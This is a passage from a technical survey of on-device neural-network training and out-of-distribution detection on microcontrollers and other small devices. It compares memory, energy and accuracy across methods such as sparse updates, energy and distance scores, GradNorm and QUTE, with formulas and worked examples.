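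Energy is a smaller obstacle than this suggests, provided the network is tiny. In *BioTrain*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained a network for brain signals on GAP9, a microcontroller with nine small parallel cores. At the measured speed, a session of 8,000 steps would take about eight minutes, and a 320 mAh battery would last for about 211 sessions. Larger networks lose this advantage once their activations no longer fit on the chip, because reading external memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading on-chip memory. *Multi-modal On-Device Learning for Monocular Depth Estimation on Ultra-low-power MCUs* (2025) describes a network that estimates distances from a single camera. Fine-tuning it on GAP9 takes 2.56 MB of memory, but the chip has only 1.5 MB, so the excess goes to a separate memory chip.

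Small devices usually store weights as 8-bit integers, which are often too coarse to record the small changes made during training. If the largest weight in a layer is 1, neighboring values are about 0.008 apart, so an adjustment of 0.001 rounds to no change. Devices can train in floating point instead, as BioTrain does, but 32-bit numbers take four times as much space as 8-bit integers.

Neural processing units speed up inference on newer chips but are of little use for backpropagation. Domingues do Amaral, Demaj and colleagues (2026) explain in *QScheduler* that many lack operations the backward pass requires. The unit in ST's STM32N6 is one of these, so the team trained the network's last layer on it using only forward passes (zeroth-order optimization). The chip's ordinary processor could still run a backward pass, but much more slowly. In 2023, Li, Tian and colleagues found a similar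 gap on phones, where existing mobile software could not run training on the graphics processor.

Even a device with enough memory to train a network may lack labeled data. Pavan and colleagues conclude that a shortage of labels often keeps published methods out of real products. Systems that work in practice plan for labels from the start. Some ask the user for a few examples, and small drones have used data from their flight controllers to label camera images. Some anomaly detectors avoid labels by learning what normal data look like. This is the most promising route for OOD detection, because a device can collect normal data as it runs, while an unfamiliar object has no correct label among the classes the network knows.

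The stored examples also take up memory. A hundred color images of 128 × 128 pixels need about 4.7 MB at one byte per color value, which is more memory than most microcontrollers have. Pavan and colleagues found that stored examples often use more memory than anything else, and that many papers don't count them.

### Training in less than 256 KB

SecDOOD's designers argue for using a server partly because they consider training on the device infeasible. The main counterexample is *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), which trained part of a small image network on a microcontroller with 320 KB of working memory and 1 MB of flash storage. For a slimmed-down MobileNetV2 processing one 128 × 128 image at a time, it cut memory use from 303 MB in PyTorch to 141 KB.

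Most of the 303 MB is software overhead. PyTorch and similar systems run on top of Python and large software libraries, which Lin and colleagues say take up over 300 MB. When they compared training methods on the microcontroller's own lean software, their techniques used 20 to 21 times less memory than updating the whole network. Since their techniques needed 141 KB, this implies that a full update would need roughly 3 MB. Removing the framework therefore reduced memory use by a factor of about 100, and changing how the network trains reduced it by another factor of 20.

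Their sparse update computes gradients only where they improve accuracy enough to justify the memory they use. Before deployment, on an ordinary computer, the researchers measured how much training each layer's weights improved accuracy and how much memory it took. They then searched for the best combination within a given memory limit. Early layers need a lot of memory because their activations are large, and late layers because they have many weights. In one resulting plan, the first 20 layers only run forward, the last 22 update their biases, and just six layers update weights. Some of those six update only an eighth or a quarter of their weights.

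Gradient rescaling makes updates to 8-bit weights work. The device stores a weight $w$ as an integer $\bar w$ with a scale $s$, so that $w \approx s\bar w$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar w} = s\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Since $s$ is much smaller than 1, the integer is larger than the real weight and its gradient is smaller, so the ratio of weight to gradient is $1/s^2$ times too large. Suppose $s = 0.01$, so the device stores a weight of 0.5 as 50. If the real weight's gradient is 0.2, a learning rate of 0.1 should lower the weight by 0.02, to 0.48. But the integer's gradient is 0.002, so the same learning rate would lower 50 by 0.0002, which rounds to zero. Multiplying the gradient by $1/s^2$ turns 0.002 into 20, so the step becomes 2 and the new integer is 48, which represents 0.48.

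Across eight image tasks, rescaling raised average accuracy from 64.9% to 73.5%, about the same as the 73.3% from 32-bit training. Lin and colleagues simulated this training on graphics cards with large batches. When they trained on one image at a time, as the microcontroller must, accuracy on five of the tasks was about two points lower.

The third technique, compile-time differentiation, moves the planning of the backward pass off the device. PyTorch determines at runtime which gradients to compute. Lin and colleagues do this before the program runs, delete the steps needed only for frozen weights, and compile the rest into a compact program for the chip. They also reorder the steps so that the device applies each gradient as soon as it is ready and then frees the memory.

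The resulting network identified whether a picture contains a person with 89.1% accuracy in 206 KB of memory, compared with 88.7% for the same network trained in the cloud. Both versions had first learned general image features from ImageNet on powerful hardware, which took about 31.5 hours of graphics-card time for one network. The microcontroller therefore adapted an existing network with two output classes, which is much easier than training one from scratch.

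### Full training of very small networks

Since then, other groups have trained whole networks on microcontrollers by making the networks small enough. *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) describes training on images with backpropagation and Adam entirely on such a chip. According to the follow-up paper, *WebSerial Vision Training for Microcontrollers* (2026), the hardware costs $15 to $40, and 20 passes through about 90 images take roughly nine minutes.

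BioTrain also trains every layer, in networks with only 4,100 and 7,900 parameters. It replaces batch normalization, which needs statistics from the whole batch at once, so the device can process one example at a time and add up the gradients. For the brain-signal network, this cut memory from 5.4 MB to 0.67 MB. In tests on new users, accuracy was 50.8% without adaptation, 74.8% with a retrained last layer, and 86.4% with full training. The study had only five subjects, whose results varied widely, and it assumes a calibration session with labeled recordings.

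So training the last layer alone gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement. With few examples, training the whole network can even give lower accuracy than training part of it. One TrainDeeploy test adapted a network from ordinary photographs to satellite images with 50 labeled examples per class. Accuracy was 64.9% after training the whole network, 76.7% after training only the head, and 81.5% after training the last two blocks and the head.

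Real applications have mostly used the training methods that need less memory and computation. Pavan and colleagues surveyed roughly 70 works in May 2026, and none of those built for a real application used memory-saving forms of backpropagation, such as sparse updates. They attribute this to researchers optimizing the learning step when the real bottleneck may be the stored examples or the labels. A few applications do train a whole small network, for example to follow hand movements from muscle signals. With the usual frozen backbone, however, most of the computation is a forward pass, so Pavan and colleagues judge that faster inference currently helps on-device learning more than faster gradient computation would.

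### Where "infeasible" is the right word

A typical microcontroller with 128 KB of memory cannot feasibly train a full image network like the one Lin and colleagues used. Even their partial training, which needs 141 KB, would not fit. Such a chip can still train a very small network or fit a simple classifier to a few measurements. Pavan and colleagues list a gesture recognizer that learns within 8 KB by averaging examples.

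A device with a few hundred kilobytes of memory can train part of a network, or all of a network that has only thousands of parameters. The STM32N6 has 4.2 MB, so a full update of Lin and colleagues' MobileNetV2, estimated to need 3 MB, might just fit, but it would have to run on the slower main processor. Calling training "infeasible" on these chips is therefore too strong, though it may still be impractical for a product with a small battery and no labels.

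Phones and robot boards have enough memory to train mobile-sized networks. Scaling up Saikumar and Varghese's MobileNet figure from 64 × 64 images to the more common 224 × 224 gives about 1.3 GB of activations for a batch of 32, which fits on an 8 GB board if other programs leave enough room. Larger networks can still exceed 8 GB. Saikumar and Varghese cite up to 15 GB for ResNet-18 in realistic use. Vehicle computers have enough memory, but manufacturers have other reasons not to train on them, mainly that nobody could test the changed network before it helps to drive the car.

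### Why federated learning doesn't remove the cost

In federated learning, many devices share the work of training one model, which can seem to avoid these limits. In each round, a server averages the devices' updates into a new model and sends it back to them.

This spreads the training steps across devices, but each step still needs the same memory. Each participating device has to run the forward pass, keep the activations and run the backward pass on its own hardware. In the ten-layer example, it would need 1,040 KB for a single image, however many other devices took part. Li, Tian and colleagues note that memory limits keep many phones from taking part, so the shared model isn't trained on their data. If the missing phones are mostly cheap ones with poor cameras, the model will be weakest on the images those phones produce.

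Federated learning also adds communication. A network with 480,000 parameters takes about 1.9 MB in 32-bit numbers, and without compression each device downloads and uploads that much in every round. Compression shrinks the messages but not the activations. Devices could save both memory and traffic by training and sharing only the head, but they would save just as much memory by training only the head without a server.

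## Which detection scores need only a forward pass?

Most common OOD scores need only a forward pass because they use features or logits that the network already computes. In practice, they differ most in how much reference data the device must store, which ranges from a single threshold to 100 MB of training examples. A few scores require backpropagation, but some scores described in terms of gradients can be computed without it.

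### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the softmax baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The maximum logit skips the softmax and takes the highest logit. The energy score combines all the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ by adding up their exponentials and taking the logarithm:

$$s_{\text{MSP}} = \max_k p_k, \qquad s_{\text{logit}} = \max_k z_k, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

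For all three scores, a higher value means the input looks more like the training data. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines energy with a minus sign in front of the logarithm, so unfamiliar inputs have high energy under that definition.

The maximum logit and the energy score work because an unfamiliar input often activates the network's learned features only weakly, which lowers all the logits together. Softmax probabilities don't show this drop because they depend only on the differences between logits. The table shows two inputs to a network with three classes.

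| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | 5 | 5.02 |
| 2, −2, −3 | 0.976 | 2 | 2.02 |

Each logit in the lower row is 3 less than the one above it. A threshold of 4 on the energy score accepts the upper input and flags the lower one, but no threshold on the softmax probability can separate them.

Liu and colleagues explain the lost information with an identity:

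$$\log s_{\text{MSP}} = s_{\text{logit}} - s_{\text{energy}}$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the signal. In one pair from the experiments, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on pictures of textures it fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. The benefit was therefore concentrated around the threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs. This suits devices that use such a threshold, but devices with a much stricter or looser one might see no gain.

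The energy score can fail when many classes receive moderately high logits. In a ten-class network, an input with one logit of 5 and nine of 0 has an energy score of 5.06, while an input with ten logits of 4 has a score of 6.30. The energy score therefore rates the second input as more familiar, although its logits favor no class. MSP ranks the first input higher, with 0.94 against 0.10, and so does the maximum logit. All three scores fail when an unknown object strongly activates the features of a known class, as a wolf might in a network trained to recognize dogs.

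A manufacturer can improve the energy score before deployment by fine-tuning the network on a large collection of outside images. Outlier exposure, an older method, trains the network to give every class the same probability on these images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) contrasts this with energy-based training, which directly widens the gap in energy between normal and outside images. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure reached an average FPR95 of 8.5% and energy-based training 3.3%. The fine-tuning adds no computation on the device. However, the outside images came from a very broad collection scraped from the web, and a maker of heart monitors or ultrasound scanners may have nothing comparable.

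### Clipping and pruning the features

The method in *ReAct* (2021) limits unusually high features before the head computes the logits. It replaces each feature $h_i$ with

$$\bar h_i = \min(h_i, c)$$

and computes a score, usually energy, from the new logits. To choose $c$, an engineer runs normal data through the network and takes a high percentile of the features. At the 90th percentile, 90% of features on normal data stay below the limit. The idea is that familiar inputs activate many features to a similar, moderate degree, while unfamiliar inputs often owe a high logit to a few extreme values.

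ASH, another method of this kind, ranks the features of each input, sets the lowest ones to zero, and multiplies the rest by $e^{S/S_{\text{top}}}$, where $S$ is the sum of all the features and $S_{\text{top}}$ is the sum of those kept. The factor is larger when the activity is spread over many features. SCALE, a later variant, applies the same factor to all the features without setting any to zero.

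To illustrate the three methods, suppose a network has four features and the logit for the top class is their sum. ReAct clips each feature at 1.5, and the other two methods use the top half of the features for $S_{\text{top}}$.

| Input | Features | Original logit | ReAct | ASH | SCALE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 13.1 | 22.8 |
| Unfamiliar | 3.8, 0.2, 0, 0 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 10.9 | 10.9 |

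The original logits are equal, but all three methods separate them. ASH gains less than SCALE here because zeroing the weaker features removes part of the familiar input's activity.

These methods suit small devices. ReAct stores one number besides the threshold, and ASH and SCALE store only the chosen percentage. The device can still classify with the original features and then run the head a second time for the score. With 512 features and ten classes, the second run takes 5,120 multiplications, a tiny fraction of what the backbone needs. However, the methods assume a particular pattern of activity. If the trained network also relies on a few strong features for familiar inputs, clipping lowers the scores of those inputs too.

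### Distances in feature space

A detector can also compare the features with those of the training data. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class average, while taking into account how much the features normally vary in each direction:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(h) = -\min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector of class $k$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together within classes. A deviation adds more to the squared distance if the feature varies little in the training data. For example, a deviation of 2 adds 1 if the feature's variance is 4, but 16 if its variance is 0.25.

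The score works badly when the features of a class don't form a single, roughly oval cloud, or when the clouds differ in shape between classes. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) measured an average AUROC of 62.0% for it on one ImageNet network and 46.8%, worse than chance, on another. They suspect that the thousand classes make the estimates unreliable. The score might do better on a device with only ten classes, but the result shows that a more elaborate formula doesn't necessarily beat a simple one.

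The nearest-neighbor score makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every feature vector to length one and stores the vectors of the training set. For a new input with scaled features $z$, the score is the negative distance to the $k$-th closest stored vector:

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(z) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

Using the $k$-th neighbor keeps one mislabeled or odd training example from making a strange input look familiar. The method's flexibility requires storage and search time, because in its simplest version the device compares each input with every stored vector. With 50,000 vectors of 512 features, that takes 25.6 million multiplications per input.

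All distance scores depend on the backbone to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. If the two overlap in its feature space, as dogs and cats did in Li, Lu and colleagues' experiment, storing more data cannot separate them.

A third kind of distance needs much less storage. fDBD measures how far the features are from the decision boundaries, the places where the network would switch from its top class $c$ to another class:

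$$s_{\text{fDBD}}(h) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq c}\frac{z_c - z_k}{\lVert w_c - w_k\rVert\;\lVert h-\bar\mu\rVert}$$

The vectors $w_c$ and $w_k$ are the head's weights for the two classes, and $\bar\mu$ is the average feature vector of the training data. Familiar inputs tend to lie deeper inside their class's region. Any input far from $\bar\mu$ is also far from most boundaries, and dividing by $\lVert h-\bar\mu\rVert$ corrects for this. The device already has the weights, so it only needs to store $\bar\mu$. Like the logit scores, fDBD fails on an unknown object whose features lie deep inside a known class's region.

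### ViM: features and logits together

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) observed in *ViM* that some OOD inputs stand out only in the features and others only in the logits. Their method, virtual-logit matching, adds a logit for "unfamiliar" and compares it with the logits of the real classes.

Before deployment, an engineer finds the directions in which the training features vary most. Familiar inputs should lie almost entirely within the space that these directions span. For a new input, the device computes the residual $r$, the part of the feature vector outside that space, and multiplies its length by a constant $\alpha$ to get the virtual logit. *In or Out?* (2023), a paper on testing OOD detectors with ImageNet, gives the constant as

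$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_k z_k^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert r^{(i)}\rVert_2}$$

with both sums taken over the training set. This makes the virtual logit about as large, on average, as the highest real logit. The OOD score is the softmax probability of the extra class, so here a high score means unfamiliar:

$$s_{\text{ViM}} = \frac{e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert}}{e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert}+\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

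Suppose the average highest logit is 10 and the average residual has length 2, so $\alpha = 5$.

| Case | Logits | Residual length | Virtual logit | ViM score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 10, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.08 |
| Strange features | 10, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 15 | 0.99 |
| Weak logits | 4, 3, 3 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.95 |

ViM combines a feature residual with the logits, so it can catch inputs with strange features that a logit score would miss and inputs with weak logits that a residual alone would miss. It still misses OOD inputs that have both a normal residual and a high logit, which is most likely for near-OOD inputs.

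### What fits in a megabyte

The table compares the reference data, stored as 32-bit numbers, for a network with 512 features and ten classes. The nearest-neighbor row is based on 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

| Score | Stored besides the network | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP, maximum logit, energy | A threshold | 4 bytes |
| ReAct | A threshold and a clipping limit | 8 bytes |
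| fDBD | One average feature vector | 2 KB |
| ViM | At most 256 directions and an offset | 0.53 MB |
| Mahalanobis | Ten class averages and a covariance matrix | 1.07 MB |
| Nearest neighbor | 50,000 feature vectors | 102 MB |

The typical microcontroller has 1 MB of flash memory, which also has to hold the network and the rest of the software, so the Mahalanobis score doesn't fit in its plain form. Almost all of its data is the covariance matrix, with $512 \times 512$ entries, while the ten averages take only 20 KB. The matrix is symmetric, so storing half of it brings the total down to about 0.55 MB. ViM needs to store at most 256 directions, because if the main space has more than 256 dimensions, the device can store the directions outside it instead.

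Reducing the number of features saves much more memory, because the matrix grows with the square of that number. With 64 features, the Mahalanobis data take about 19 KB and would fit easily. The nearest-neighbor data shrink only in proportion to the number of features, to 12.8 MB. To keep them under 100 KB, an engineer would have to cut the stored set to about 390 vectors, or 39 per class, and check whether so few examples still cover the variation in normal data.

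Larger devices can run out of memory too. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so a full nearest-neighbor store would take 10.5 GB, too much for the 8 GB Jetson board. The Mahalanobis data for the same network would take only about 25 MB.

### Scores that need a real backward pass

ODIN adjusts the input itself before scoring it. The device first runs a forward pass, then backpropagates all the way to the pixels to find out how each one affects the probability of the top class. It shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises this probability, and runs a second forward pass on the result:

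$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x)\right)$$

ODIN divides the logits for $\tilde x$ by a constant temperature, applies the softmax, and uses the maximum probability as the score. Huang and colleagues explain that shifting the input to $\tilde x$ tends to raise this probability more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores.

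ODIN needs no weight gradients, so in the ten-layer network from the discussion of training memory it would take about 240 KB of memory, little more than inference. The extra computation and the backward operations, which many neural processing units lack, are greater obstacles than memory. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, found that ODIN took 3.2 times the arithmetic of plain inference and, in their software, twice the memory.

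The results don't clearly justify ODIN's backward pass. On CIFAR-100, Gu, Qiao and Li found an FPR95 of 58.1% for ODIN and 68.5% for the energy score. On ImageNet, Huang, Geng and Li found the energy score slightly ahead, at 71.0% against 73.0% for ODIN. A device can avoid the backward pass by dropping ODIN's pixel shift and keeping the temperature, but the resulting score is only a rescaled softmax.

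The Mahalanobis score has an optional input preprocessing step of the same kind. Published "Mahalanobis" results may include this step, so an engineer who wants the forward-only version needs results for the variant without it.

*Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) uses gradients from every layer. The method labels the input as belonging to all classes at once, computes the loss for that label and backpropagates it through the whole network. The size of the gradient in each layer indicates how much the network would have to change to fit the label, and a small second network uses these sizes to classify the input as normal or anomalous. Because the method computes weight gradients, it needs as much activation memory as full training. The second network is trained on labeled examples of the same anomalies it is tested on, so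 the test results provide little evidence of how well it detects unanticipated ones.

### Gradient scores that don't need one

GradNorm, the score that Huang, Geng and Li proposed, also starts from a gradient. It takes as its loss the divergence between a uniform distribution, in which each of the $K$ classes has probability $1/K$, and the network's softmax output:

$$D = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k - \log K$$

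The score is the size of this loss's gradient with respect to the head's weights. Computing it seems to call for backpropagation, but the head is a linear layer, and the gradient has a simple closed form. The loss changes with logit $j$ at the rate $p_j - 1/K$. As in any linear layer, each weight's gradient is its input, here a feature, times the rate for its output:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial W_{ij}} = h_i\left(p_j-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

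Adding up the absolute values of all these entries gives a product of two sums:

$$s_{\text{GradNorm}} = \left(\sum_i |h_i|\right)\left(\sum_j \left|p_j-\frac{1}{K}\right|\right)$$

The left factor is the total size of the features, and the right factor measures how far the output is from uniform. The device can compute both after a forward pass. The logits (5, 1, 0) and (2, −2, −3) both give a right factor of 1.28 because their softmax probabilities are identical. If the total feature sizes are 20 and 8, the GradNorm scores are 25.7 and 10.3, so GradNorm can separate two inputs that are indistinguishable from their softmax probabilities alone.

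Both factors contribute. On ImageNet, the feature sum alone had an FPR95 of 71.0%, the output term alone 73.2%, and their product 54.7%. Huang, Geng and Li also tried the gradient of every weight in the network, which does need a full backward pass, and got a worse FPR95 of 69.4%, so the score loses nothing by leaving out backpropagation. The score worked less well on larger networks, with FPR95 rising from 55.8% to 66.2% when they made the same network three times as wide.

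Gradient Short-Circuit, from 2025, is harder to classify. Its published algorithm has an explicit backward step, which computes the gradient of the top class's logit with respect to the features. It then sets the 5% of features with the largest gradients to zero, estimates the new logits and computes an energy score from them. The reasoning is that an OOD input often gets its high logit from a few sensitive features, while a familiar input's logit draws on more of them.

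By default, the method works on the features just before the head. If the head is a plain linear layer, the top logit is $z_c = w_c^{\top}h + b_c$, and its gradient with respect to the features is the weight vector $w_c$. That vector is the same for every input assigned to class $c$. The device therefore doesn't need to backpropagate. It can store in advance, for each class, which features to remove. For ten classes and 512 features, that means ten lists of about 26 positions. The new logits follow exactly from

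$$z_k' = z_k - \sum_{i\in I_c} W_{ik}\,h_i$$

where $I_c$ is the list for the top class. This takes about 260 multiplications. Gu and colleagues measured 2.1 times the arithmetic of ordinary inference for their version with a backward step, so the shortcut would save nearly all of the overhead.

They treat the new logits as an approximation and report an average error in the energy score of 0.06 on familiar inputs and 0.10 on OOD inputs. With a plain linear head, however, the only error would come from rounding, so their implementation may include a nonlinear step, such as a ReLU, between the chosen features and the head. If it does, the device would need a very short backward pass or an equivalent formula for that step.

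Versions that act earlier in the network need partial backpropagation and improve detection little. On CIFAR-100, removing features only after the network's second block gave an FPR95 of 35.2%, compared with 23.2% for removing them just before the head. Doing both gave 22.0%. A device maker could therefore use the forward-only version, which removes features just before the head, and accept an FPR95 about one percentage point higher.

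The method's lead over other scores needs an independent check. For several of those scores, including MSP, energy and ReAct, the reported ImageNet results are identical to two decimals on MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50. Two different networks would almost never produce identical results, so at least one set of comparisons is probably wrong.

### How much the ranking depends on training

Researchers usually test new scores on networks trained with a standard recipe. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) checked how well the results carry over to networks trained in other ways. It applied 21 scores to 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet in different ways, and tested them on eight OOD datasets. These ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and artificial images that imitate faults such as a failing sensor.

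Over all 56 networks, classification accuracy was almost unrelated to AUROC for OOD detection, with a rank correlation of 0.04, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.38 among networks less accurate than the original ResNet-50 (76.2%) and −0.08 among more accurate ones. Researchers have often assumed that a more accurate classifier is better at detecting OOD inputs, but this held only for the less accurate group.

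Some popular training methods for raising accuracy made detection considerably worse. MixUp trains on blends of two images, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. The TorchVision 2 recipe uses both, along with label smoothing, which discourages fully confident predictions. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 with the original training recipe. The table gives AUROC averaged over all 21 scores and eight datasets, and FPR95 on nature photographs from iNaturalist.

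| Training recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 76.2% | 89.1% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

The study used Zhang and colleagues' software, so FPR95 here should again be the share of normal inputs flagged. ReAct was much better than the maximum logit with the original recipe but worse with TorchVision 2, where it flagged almost nine in ten normal images. The newer recipes squeeze the features into a narrower range and push many of them toward zero, which removes the difference between moderate and extreme activity that clipping depends on.

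Higher accuracy doesn't always mean worse detection. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of the same image, reached 77.6% accuracy and an average AUROC of 89.7%, both slightly higher than the original's. Two other recipes had accuracies of 79.9% and 80.2% but average AUROCs of 86.7% and 75.7%. Averaging over 21 scores also understates how well some networks could perform in practice, since a manufacturer would choose one score that suits the network.

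That choice matters more than finding the best score in general. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the type of OOD data, 21% to the particular combination of network and score, about 10% to the network alone, and only 7% to the score alone.

SCALE had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21, but its results varied widely with the training recipe. GRAM came second at 6.5 and varied much less. It checks whether the features within each of several layers vary together as they did on the training data. This needs only a forward pass, but the device has to compute each layer's statistics before discarding its activations, and has to store reference values for those statistics. Averaged over the networks, GRAM lost 1.7 points of AUROC relative to the original network, and fDBD lost 2.2. MSP ranked low on average. GradNorm was also among the weaker scores, and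 did best on networks close to the original.

MSP may still be useful to a device maker because it is good at flagging familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. It separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 84.8%, while GRAM scored 50.0%, which is chance level. But this sensitivity to mistakes hurts MSP as an OOD detector. It separated OOD inputs from correctly classified images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. GRAM reached 89.7% in both cases. MSP's sensitivity is therefore useful for warning that an answer may be wrong, but GRAM is better for detecting new kinds of object, perhaps to collect examples for later training.

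For networks trained with heavy augmentation or regularization, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbor, GRAM and a refined Mahalanobis score. Two of these three are among the scores that need the most storage, which makes them hard to use on a microcontroller. fDBD looks like the best compromise there, since it was nearly as steady as GRAM and stores only 2 KB. This is an extrapolation, because ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and the study included no network small enough for such a chip. In a smaller check with four vision transformers, distance and statistics scores also held up, while the clipping and pruning methods got much worse.

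Krumpl and colleagues also tuned each score's settings on a validation set that included OOD images. A manufacturer without such images would have to use default settings and might see weaker results, especially for SCALE, ASH and ReAct, which each use a percentage that has to suit the network. But the manufacturer usually controls the training recipe too. A recipe that leaves the features intact could let a small device use a score that stores only one or two numbers, perhaps with a few points less accuracy.

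## What does detection cost on real hardware?

On a microcontroller, a detector that reuses the classifier's own network can add as little as 2% to the time per input. A detector with its own neural network adds more time and competes with the device's main task for processor time and memory. On a small robot in 2021, such a detector scored every obstacle high enough to trigger a stop, but in some trials it finished only after the robot had crashed.

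### Learning from early exits, then deleting them

An early exit is an extra output, attached partway through a network, that predicts the class. An early-exit ensemble averages the predictions of several early exits and the final output from a single forward pass. If the outputs disagree, the highest averaged probability falls, so a device can use that probability as its OOD score.

Early exits are weak classifiers on their own. In one small CIFAR-10 network, exits after the first and second of three stages reached 60% and 71% accuracy, compared with 84% for the final output. Early-exit ensembles compensate with extra layers at each exit, which add 397,000 parameters in this network. *QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) avoids most of these extra parameters by using early exits only during training.

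QUTE attaches several extra heads to the end of the network and pairs each one with an early exit. Each head and its paired exit contain an identical small convolutional layer. Before every training batch, the training program copies that layer's weights from the exit into the head, overwriting the head's previous weights. Backpropagation then updates the whole network with the copied weights in place, so the network learns to produce final features that work with the early exits' filters. Because the exits are at different depths, the heads learn to classify the same features in different ways. For the last 10% of training, the program freezes the backbone and lets the heads become more different from each other.

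The engineer then deletes the early exits, along with the original output, which Ghanathe and Wilton found overconfident. The device runs the backbone once, passes the features to the $K$ remaining heads and averages their probabilities:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)$$

If one head gives a class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, the device reports 0.7. The heads add 8,200 parameters to the CIFAR-10 network, about a fiftieth of what the early-exit ensemble adds. When Ghanathe and Wilton trained the same architecture without the copying, it was 15% worse on average at detecting drops in its own accuracy.

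The measurements come from two microcontroller boards. The larger has 512 KB of working memory, runs at 216 MHz and typically draws 285 milliwatts. The smaller has 64 KB, runs at 80 MHz and draws 25 milliwatts. The table gives code size and time per input for recognizing spoken words, CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten digits.

| Board and task | Plain network | QUTE | Early-exit ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
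| Large, speech | 295 KB, 22.7 ms | 298 KB, 24.1 ms | 362 KB, 51.7 ms |
| Large, photographs | 344 KB, 58.0 ms | 355 KB, 59.6 ms | 736 KB, 65.4 ms |
| Small, speech | 85 KB, 160.7 ms | 93 KB, 173.1 ms | 158 KB, 376.3 ms |
| Small, photographs | 188 KB, 291.2 ms | 201 KB, 298.1 ms | Does not fit |
| Small, digits | 100 KB, 5.0 ms | 108 KB, 5.8 ms | 114 KB, 23.7 ms |

Ghanathe and Wilton report that their models have 59% fewer parameters than the early-exit ensemble and 31% lower latency on average. Code size, which also includes the software that runs the network, is 5% to 52% smaller. The latency figure is the average of two tests on the larger board, where latency fell by 53% for speech and 9% for photographs.

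For a device maker with no detector, the plain network is the more relevant baseline. QUTE adds 2% to 16% to its latency and 1% to 10% to its code size. The 16% increase is for handwritten digits and is less than a millisecond.

The detector also uses little energy. At its typical power draw, the smaller board uses about 7.5 millijoules to classify a photograph with QUTE, including 0.17 millijoules for the detector. If the board classified one photograph every second and used no other power, a 2,400-joule battery, roughly a coin cell, would last a little under four days. Leaving out the detector would extend that by about two hours.

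### Predicting what the next layer will do

*SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati et al., 2025) detects unfamiliar inputs from activations inside the network instead of from its output. On normal data, the activations of one layer largely determine those of the next. SNAP-UQ learns this relationship in the middle of the network and just before the head, then measures how far each new input departs from it.

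At each point, the device first shrinks the activations of the earlier layer, $a_{\ell-1}$, to a short summary. This projection multiplies them by a small table of weights $P_\ell$ and averages over the positions in the image, which typically leaves 32 to 128 numbers:

$$z_\ell = P_\ell\, a_{\ell-1}$$

Two tiny linear layers use the summary to predict the next layer's activations. One predicts the mean $\mu_i$ of each activation, and the other predicts its variance $\sigma_i^2$, which describes how much the activation normally varies around that mean. The device then computes the real activations $a_i$, as it would anyway, and standardizes the errors by dividing each one by its expected spread $\sigma_i$. It squares the results $u_i$ and averages them over the layer's $d$ activations:

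$$u_i = \frac{a_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \bar e_\ell = \frac{u_1^2+u_2^2+\dots+u_d^2}{d}$$

Finally, it adds up the errors from the two points with weights $w_\ell$ that sum to one:

$$S = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,\bar e_\ell$$

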